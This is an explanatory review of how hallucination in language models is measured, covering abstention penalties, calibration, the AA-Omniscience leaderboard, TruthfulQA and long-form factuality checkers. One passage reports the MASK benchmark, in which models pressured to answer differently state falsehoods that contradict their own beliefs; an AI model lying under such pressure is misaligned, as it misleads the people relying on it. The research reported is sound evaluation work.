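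With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of declined questions by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models decline 5.5 points less often, the opposite of what the rule requires. For up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, no fixed estimate of the chance of being right could explain the decisions across thresholds. For instance, a model might decline a question at 50% and answer it at 75%.

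Moon concludes that a high rate of declining is not evidence that a model is following the rule. The model may only be responding to the presence of an option to decline. The experiment gives reason to doubt that stating a penalty will be enough, but it does not refute the argument about incentives, which concerns what a scoring rule rewards and not whether today's models respond to it. The models were also much smaller than those in the *Nature* article. Eight further open models, of up to 32 billion parameters, responded only slightly more to the threshold when given the extra line.

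### Whether models know when they are right

A penalty for wrong answers can make declining the better choice for a model, but it doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this limitation of its own scoring rule, which sets the same kind of threshold. To apply such a rule correctly, a model must be well calibrated. For example, the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right about 75% of the time.

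To choose which questions to decline, a model must be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 40% of questions right and reports 40% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, provided early evidence that a model can learn to estimate whether it will answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, recorded which were right, and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, its chance of answering correctly. On TriviaQA questions held back from training, the predictions were very well calibrated and did quite well at separating the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

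Two years earlier, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) had found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers were poorly calibrated. The difference between the two results is not a clean measure of progress, because Kadavath and colleagues trained their model specifically to make these predictions.

The SimpleQA paper measured calibration in two ways. The first was to ask models to state a percentage confidence with each answer. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but all the models were overconfident. The second was to ask a model each question 100 times and count how often it gave its most common answer. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model, accuracy roughly matched this frequency, so an answer it gave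 60 times in 100 had about a 60% chance of being correct. The consistency check works for the same reason, as two separate attempts are more likely to agree on a fact the model knows than on a guess.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) notes that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before replying, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that reasoning may help a model recognize when it doesn't know. The results from Mohamadi and colleagues don't support this as a general rule, since the reasoning models they tested were among the least responsive to penalties.

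A model can know more than another but be worse at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Training can also change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge. Moon compared models before and after a training stage that uses people's preferences between replies. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy changed by only half a point.

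A calibration score can't replace a count of wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam includes a measure of calibration error, which readers sometimes take as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence and have no calibration error. A model that answered everything correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest error possible.

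Testers can also apply the threshold themselves by asking for a model's confidence and discarding answers that fall below it. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score improved from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other nine models also improved. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but did not use it. This is partly true, but all ten scores remained below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

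Moon had more success on easier questions by first correcting the models' confidence. Moon asked each model, in a separate chat, whether its answer was right, and used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability that the answer was right. With a 50% threshold for answering, the small models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When they had to answer every question, the same models got 35–61% right.

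The correction did not carry over reliably to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined every question. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction made the models more cautious than necessary.

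## Comparing accuracy with hallucination across models

Someone choosing among models needs to know whether the more accurate ones give fewer false answers. SimpleQA's 2024 results weakly suggested that they give more, but covered only eight models from two companies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, compared 36 models on 6,000 questions and reported accuracy and hallucination separately.

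### How AA-Omniscience works

The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write them from authoritative publications, then used the results of models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (the answer is Faulkner County). GPT-5 also revised or dropped unclear questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

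The models have no access to search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know it or need more information, because that is better than a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two possible philosophers, the reply counts as not attempted. The answers graded incorrect are therefore closer to confident falsehoods than those in SimpleQA, which include tentative guesses.

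The grading instructions are slightly inconsistent. They accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is 100 million, but give only partial credit for "28.1 million" when the reference answer is 28. This could shift a model's results slightly but is unlikely to explain differences of tens of points.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

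The score runs from −100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. No model declined more than 58% of the questions.

### Which model hallucinates least

Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the conditional rate. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 gave no correct answer to 61% of the questions and had a conditional rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

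The table gives the same calculation for four models. The error rates when attempting leave out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

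GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate than both but gave fewer wrong answers, which put it first on the index with a score of 4.8.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, has the best result in two columns and the worst in the other two. It gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5. But the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's, since more than half of each model's answers were wrong.

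Partial answers make the last comparison less exact. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, but Haiku's correct and wrong answers add up to only about 38%, so at least 4% of its replies must have been partially correct. Counting these as attempts would lower Haiku's error rate to 52% or less. It would also lower GPT-5's rate by an unknown amount.

Whether Haiku is the safer choice depends on what happens to the questions it declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search or other tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can pass the question to those tools. If the user has no other source, Haiku's refusals prevent many false answers but leave most questions unanswered.

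The best model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Model size

Jackson and colleagues found that among models with published weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest.

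More recent models differ even more. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes the leaderboard, gives a hallucination rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The post uses this gap to argue against building larger models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models come from different companies, which may have trained them quite differently.

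If the conditional rate is unrelated to size, larger models will still tend to give fewer wrong answers than smaller ones, because they answer more questions correctly. Suppose two models both have a conditional rate of 60%, but the smaller one answers 20% of the questions correctly and the larger one 50%. The smaller model gives wrong answers to 48% of all questions and the larger one to 30%. With the same conditional rate, though, larger models are no more likely to abstain on the questions they can't answer.

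### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on the original questions. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 leaderboard, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, as quoted by arrowtsx.dev, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and an index score of 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so it answered about 20% wrongly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, correct answers rose by 24 points and wrong answers fell by 29. Ranking these three models by accuracy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by fewest wrong answers.

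The same method would have failed for Google's models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, so it gave a wrong answer to more than four-fifths of the questions it did not answer correctly. It also led a set of factuality tests run by Google DeepMind (2025), with an overall score of 68.8%. Its error rate on the closed-book part of those tests was 35% lower than its predecessor's.

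The next major change among Google's large models came with Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis tested in September 2026. Its accuracy was 50%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's, but its index score of 42 implies that it answered only about 8% of all questions incorrectly, about four-fifths fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

Argon's score of 42 is almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43, but GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 12 more wrong ones. These differences nearly cancel out because the index deducts one point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues mention a deduction of half a point as an alternative, which would put GPT-6 Astra ahead by 53 to 46. With a deduction of three points, Argon would lead by 26 to 3.

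A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it hardly answers any questions, which makes it of little help to most people. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. That means it answered at most about one question in 100 incorrectly. A model that small is unlikely to know the answers to many expert questions, so it almost certainly declined nearly all of them.

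### The current leaderboard

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test now has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Index scores fell by an average of 2 points, so small differences between scores from the two versions mean little.

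The next table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are calculated from the published ones. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5's index score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when attempting |
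|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

Among these four models, all three error rates rise with accuracy, so choosing the most accurate model means choosing the one with the highest error rates. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 20 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also 20 more wrong ones.

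This pattern may not hold for the many other models on the leaderboard. These four are among the leaders in accuracy, in low hallucination or in the index that combines them. The table leaves out models that do badly on everything, which can make it look as if there is a trade-off even when the full group has none.

Gemini 4 Carbon comes closest to combining high accuracy with a low hallucination rate. It was 10 points less accurate than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Compared with Argon, it gave 10 more correct answers per 100 questions and two or three more wrong ones. This is a net benefit unless a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

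Argon's rate fell from 15% on the original questions to 4% on version 1.1. It made only about 8 errors per 100 original questions, so correcting faulty questions could have removed a large share of its apparent errors. But GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, so the reason for Argon's improvement is unclear.

Not all of the most accurate models have followed Google's approach. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The rate for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%.

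GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but it did not necessarily give more wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, so it can rise when a model learns more answers. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68 questions in 100 correctly and 22 wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 10. If it learned the answers to five of those 10, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but out of 27 questions not answered correctly instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%.

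This can lower a model's overall grade. The company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of different abilities, weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. In the example, the five extra correct answers would reduce the points the model earns on these two parts from about 8.4 to 8.2. The wrong-answer share avoids this problem because its denominator stays the same.

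### Falsehoods that many people believe

Most AA-Omniscience questions concern specialist facts that a model may never have learned well. A model can also be wrong because it has learned a popular falsehood. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for this. They wrote its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system, but a model trained on many jokes and warnings about them may answer that they grow in the stomach.

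In the original experiments, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to training models to imitate text, since a model that gets better at imitation also gets better at reproducing common falsehoods. The scoring also affected the results, because they counted replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful. They therefore also measured whether replies were informative, and larger models tended to do better on that measure.

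These results are the opposite of those on TriviaQA, where larger models have scored higher since the first closed-book experiments. Quiz writers mostly ask about facts that reliable sources state often and consistently, so the most common answer is usually right, whereas on TruthfulQA it is often wrong. A high TriviaQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid repeating popular myths.

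Methods that reduce guessing may also be less effective against misconceptions. Asking each question twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, helps when the model is unsure and guesses differently each time. But a model that has learned a common myth may give the same false answer twice and pass the check.

### Whether factuality scores mostly measure ability

Later chat models did much better on TruthfulQA, which raised the separate question of whether the test measured anything beyond general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined this question for tests that developers cite as evidence of safety. They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between the models. They then measured how closely results on each safety test followed that score.

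Ren and colleagues found a close positive correlation between models' capability and their TruthfulQA scores, whereas in 2021 larger models had scored lower. Models had changed since then, particularly through training on human feedback, and their study used a multiple-choice version of the test. The relationship between ability and truthfulness thus depends on which models researchers compare and how they ask the questions.

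Ren and colleagues also found that the Brier score, which rewards both correct answers and suitable confidence, followed general ability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone followed it much less closely. A score that includes accuracy can therefore improve because a model answers more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence is no better at indicating which answers are right.

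Ren and others tried to separate accuracy from honesty in their 2025 benchmark, MASK. They first asked a model about a fact in neutral conditions to establish its belief, then pressured it to answer differently. They counted a false statement as dishonest only if it contradicted that belief. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. MASK measures deliberate falsehoods, not sincere mistakes, so it does not give a hallucination rate.

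Jackson and colleagues made a similar comparison for hallucination, setting each model's Omniscience Index beside its score on the 2025 version of the Intelligence Index, which combined ten other tests. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well on general ability but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate, but they support this with a chart and examples and do not report a correlation.

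Results from late 2026 suggest that, of the two parts of the Omniscience Index, accuracy is more closely related to general ability than hallucination rate is. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second in November on both the Intelligence Index and AA-Omniscience accuracy. In Artificial Analysis's October results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but scored only 50 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, so some agreement between the two is built in.

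If accuracy mostly follows general ability, a buyer will often learn little from a model's high accuracy score beyond what its other results already showed. Two models of similar ability can still differ greatly in how often they guess, as Argon and GPT-6 Astra did in September, when both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Researchers can use partial correlation to test whether accuracy predicts hallucination after adjusting for differences in general ability.

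## Testing whether short answers predict long ones

The questions in TriviaQA, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have brief answers, such as a name or a date. People also ask chatbots to explain a subject or describe someone's life, and a reply of several paragraphs can contain dozens of factual claims. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, it left open whether models that give correct short answers also write accurate long replies. Later experiments have partly answered this question.

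A quiz question specifies which fact the model must supply. A prompt such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" lets the model select the facts, so it can mention her two Nobel Prizes and leave out her schoolteachers. A model with little knowledge can therefore write a more accurate reply than a model with far more, if the first stays within its knowledge and the second adds uncertain details. Quizzes don't test this selection, so even a sound quiz score could be a poor guide to the accuracy of long replies.

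### Checking a long reply

No answer key can list every true thing a model might say about Marie Curie. Researchers therefore use a language model to split the reply into claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a model judge whether the evidence supports it. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress becomes three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, its background is white, and it is square.

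FActScore, an early method from 2023, checks each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article and reports *precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with relying on a single article. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's article does not say who directed the film.

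In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind released LongFact, a set of requests on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks the replies using Google searches. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE agreed with paid human raters on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

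A model can get high precision by saying very little, so many researchers add a measure of how much it says. If a reply makes T claims, S of which the evidence supports, the measures are:

- Precision = S ÷ T
- Recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1 at K = the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall, and the researchers have to choose it. The choice can decide which of two replies scores higher, as in this invented example:

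| Reply | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 | F1 at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 9 true | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30 claims, 21 true | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Someone worried about being misled would also want to know that the first reply contains one false claim and the second nine. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) set K to the median number of claims in the replies they were comparing. Adding or removing models changed this median, which could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for the same replies.

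Leaving out recall can also change which model looks best. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested how accurately models described data they were given, so the researchers had a complete list of the facts to cover. Precision alone favored models that said less, and adding coverage to the score changed the ranking.

These measures usually treat all claims as equally important. Ning and colleagues describe two replies to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each reply contains four claims, one of them false, so both have a precision of 75%, even though the second fails to answer the question. Ning and colleagues give more weight to claims that appear in the answers of several strong models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also accounts for importance when measuring recall.

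The checkers make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting true claims. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its search missed the evidence for some true claims, so a precision of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the claims were false.

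### The same facts, asked alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tests whether a model that correctly answers a standalone question also gets that fact right in a longer reply. Its dataset, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions about different facts and one longer request for all five. The researchers checked these 3,600 questions and requests by hand and corrected errors in 77.

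They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time and, separately, the 600 longer requests. Both formats cover the same facts, so not knowing a fact should affect a model's short and long answers equally.

Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in each format, and all but the two smallest did better when asked one question at a time. For nearly every model, the answers in the two formats were either both right or both wrong for 73–78% of the facts. Two wrong answers counted as agreement even if they differed. For example, a model could date a war to "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other, when the right answer was 264 to 241 BCE.

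For every model, more of this agreement came from facts it got wrong both times than from facts it got right both times. The share right both times minus the share wrong both times ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. With agreement of about 75%, the model at −0.01 was right both times on about 37% of the facts and wrong both times on 38%, while the model at −0.51 was right both times on 12% and wrong both times on 63%.

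The researchers conclude from the similar agreement rates that this level of consistency is intrinsic to language models and doesn't improve with size. But a model that is usually wrong will often be wrong in both formats by chance. The weakest model got roughly a quarter of the facts right in each format, so its answers would have agreed on about 63% of the facts even if the two formats had been unrelated. For a stronger model that gets half the facts right, chance agreement is only 50%, so an agreement rate of 75% is much further above chance.

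If the model at the top of the range answers a question correctly, the figures imply a 60% to 75% chance that it will also get that fact right in a longer reply. The exact chance depends on how many of the disagreements were facts the model got right only when asked about them alone, which the researchers say was the more common kind.

Accuracy also fell with a fact's position in the longer request, from 51.3% for the first of the five facts to 30.1% for the last. The researchers suggest that supplying several facts puts a growing load on the model, but part of the drop may come from the questions themselves. Accuracy on the first fact was higher than most models' overall accuracy on the short questions, and adding four more questions is unlikely to make a fact easier to recall. The first question about each topic was therefore probably easier than average, and the last may have been harder.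 Asking the same questions alone and comparing accuracy at each position would show how much of the drop comes from the longer request.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next would be correct was 57%, and after three errors it was 24%. Each error may lead to another. But runs would also appear if a model knew a lot about some topics and little about others, which is plausible because half of SLAQ's topics are obscure.

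The researchers switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both its short and long answers, the two answers relied on more of the same components than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple classifier could tell these two cases apart from the amount of overlap about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a longer request can lead a model to use different components to retrieve a fact, which sometimes fails. However, the difference in overlap was modest, and the association does not establish the cause.

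### How length affects accuracy

SLAQ specifies the facts a long reply should contain, whereas Zhao and colleagues left the content to the model and varied only the requested length. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their checker first compared each claim with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search if the page did not support the claim. On a sample of 786 claims, the checker agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

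The precision of the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the share of unsupported claims rose from about 5.5% to 9.5%. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains eight or nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

One of three possible causes that Zhao and colleagues tested was that an early error leads to later ones. They changed a fact in the opening sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and across everything after the opening sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear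 effect on the claims after that.

This result may help explain the runs in SLAQ. Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own reply, which removes the effect of how well the model knows the subject. SLAQ pools easy and hard topics, so its figures may mostly reflect that effect. The two experiments used different models, though, and small models may be more prone to building on their own mistakes.

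The second possible cause was the amount of text the model had already written. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, then wrote 200 words about the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8%, however much text came before it.

The third was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of someone's life with 400 words split between two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two parts. In one example, a 100-word biography of an Indian judge correctly dated his appointment as chief justice of a state's high court to 2010, while the 200-word version dated it to 2009.

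Zhao and colleagues conclude that precision falls with length mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. This also helps explain how GPT-4o could have a precision of more than 90% in biographies even though it answered only 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. In a biography it could begin with the facts it knew best, but it could not choose SimpleQA's questions, which were deliberately hard. A request for more detail makes the two tasks more alike, because the model has to go beyond its best-known facts.

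### Agreement on facts and agreement on rankings

Someone choosing between models does not need to know whether each model gets the same facts right in both formats. The buyer needs to know whether the model with the better quiz score also writes the more accurate long replies. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions alone and then supply the same facts in longer replies:

| Model | Right when asked alone | Right in the long reply | Right both times | Correctness agrees |
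|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 | 31 | 80% |
| B | 45 | 43 | 34 | 80% |

Both models have higher agreement than those in SLAQ, yet A leads on short questions and B leads on long replies. Conversely, if every model lost 20 points in long replies, many facts would change from right to wrong, but the ranking would stay the same. SLAQ's 73–78% agreement therefore does not show whether a quiz can predict how models rank on long replies.

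SLAQ also tested only small models, so it doesn't show how leading models behave. Much of the small models' agreement between short and long answers came from facts they could not supply in either format. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly has few such facts, so its agreement would depend mostly on how reliably it repeats what it knows. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall facts it had learned. The form of a request could therefore still matter for large models.

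Results from Bang and colleagues allow a direct comparison of rankings. Their HalluLens benchmark includes 5,000 short questions and 250 requests for a paragraph or more, both based on Wikipedia, and they gave both to 13 chat models from 2024. Six of the models show how the results can differ (all figures in percent):

| Model | Short: correct | Short: error rate when attempting | Short: declined | Long: precision | Long: declined |
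|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 45.2 | 4.1 | 71.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 | 50.2 | 20.0 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 8.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2 | 75.5 | 1.1 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7 | 51.3 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 48.4 | 83.1 | 45.4 | 22.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku ranked tenth of the 13 models on short-answer accuracy but second on long-form precision. Mistral Nemo ranked sixth on short-answer accuracy and last on precision. Across all 13, the two measures have a rank correlation of about 0.49. That is below the 0.56 or so needed to make chance an unlikely explanation, so it is weak evidence of a relationship. Without GPT-4o, which came first on both measures, the correlation drops to about 0.35.

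The error rate when attempting was a somewhat better guide to precision in long replies. Models with a lower error rate on short questions tended to have higher precision, with a rank correlation of about 0.62. This makes sense because both measures leave out what the model chose not to say. Short-answer accuracy had a similar correlation, about 0.60, with F1 at 32, which rewards stating many true facts as well as avoiding false ones. So accuracy may be more useful for predicting how much correct information a long reply contains than how much of it is false.

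The short questions included obscure subjects, while the long requests avoided them because too many models would have declined. This difference could have weakened the correlations. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the short questions but 9% of the long requests; for Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 83% and 23%. The difference in subjects probably explains part of these gaps, but a model that often admits ignorance in a quiz may still do so less often when asked to write a paragraph.

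The larger model in a family does not always write more accurate long replies. In the Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models had higher short-answer accuracy and higher long-form precision. But Mistral Nemo and Claude 3 Sonnet were more accurate on short questions than the smaller models in their families and had lower precision in long replies.

Precision scores from different studies are not comparable. Bang and colleagues reported a precision of 71% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Zhao and colleagues reported more than 90% for the same version. The two studies used different requests, and Bang and colleagues accepted only evidence from selected Wikipedia passages. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web searches with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote full biographies, and the models ranked in a different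 order.

### Whether improvements carry over

Developers often use short questions to test whether a new method makes a model more factual, but the results can be misleading, even when the method changes only how the model chooses its words. In 2024, a method proposed by Jin and colleagues raised the TriviaQA score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 66.7% to 72.4%, and the FActScore precision of its biographies from 58.0% to 63.9%. Always choosing the most likely next word gave a lower TriviaQA score, 69.7%, but almost the same precision, 63.8%.

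Another method in the same comparison adjusted the model's internal activity to try to make it more truthful. It scored 21 points lower than choosing the most likely word on TriviaQA, but only 1.4 points lower on biographies. A developer relying on TriviaQA would have greatly overestimated the damage to long replies. With most of these methods, however, only about 40% of the replies contained any biographical information, so the precision scores for biographies cover a minority of the requests.

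More recent methods train the model itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on a mixture of short questions and long requests. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. A long reply earned a full point for accuracy only if every claim in it was correct, with deductions for formatting errors and for saying too little. The table shows the version of the training that the researchers preferred:

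| Model | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | Biographies: precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5% | 61.5% | 1.9% | 51.1% | 19.1% | 19.7 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 45.9% | 27.9% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 2.7% | 70.6% | 28.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 45.4% | 28.9% | 1.8% | 13.0% | 75.7% | 8.0 |

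After training, both models gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, and the precision of their biographies rose. On LongFact, precision rose from 84.7% to 91.2% for MiMo and from 89.9% to 97.3% for Qwen. SimpleQA accuracy did not reflect these improvements, since it barely changed for MiMo and fell for Qwen.

The models also wrote less. For MiMo, the average number of true claims per biography fell from about 3.8 to 3.1, while the number of false ones fell from 15.9 to 8.2. For Qwen, true claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 and false ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, however, each model lost more than five true claims per reply. Rewarding a larger number of claims instead made the replies longer but less accurate.

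Part of the improvement came from the models declining to write biographies. After training, Qwen declined about 30% of requests and MiMo about 20%. The share of Qwen's replies with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but this includes replies that made no claims, so only about 14% of requests produced a biography with facts and no errors.

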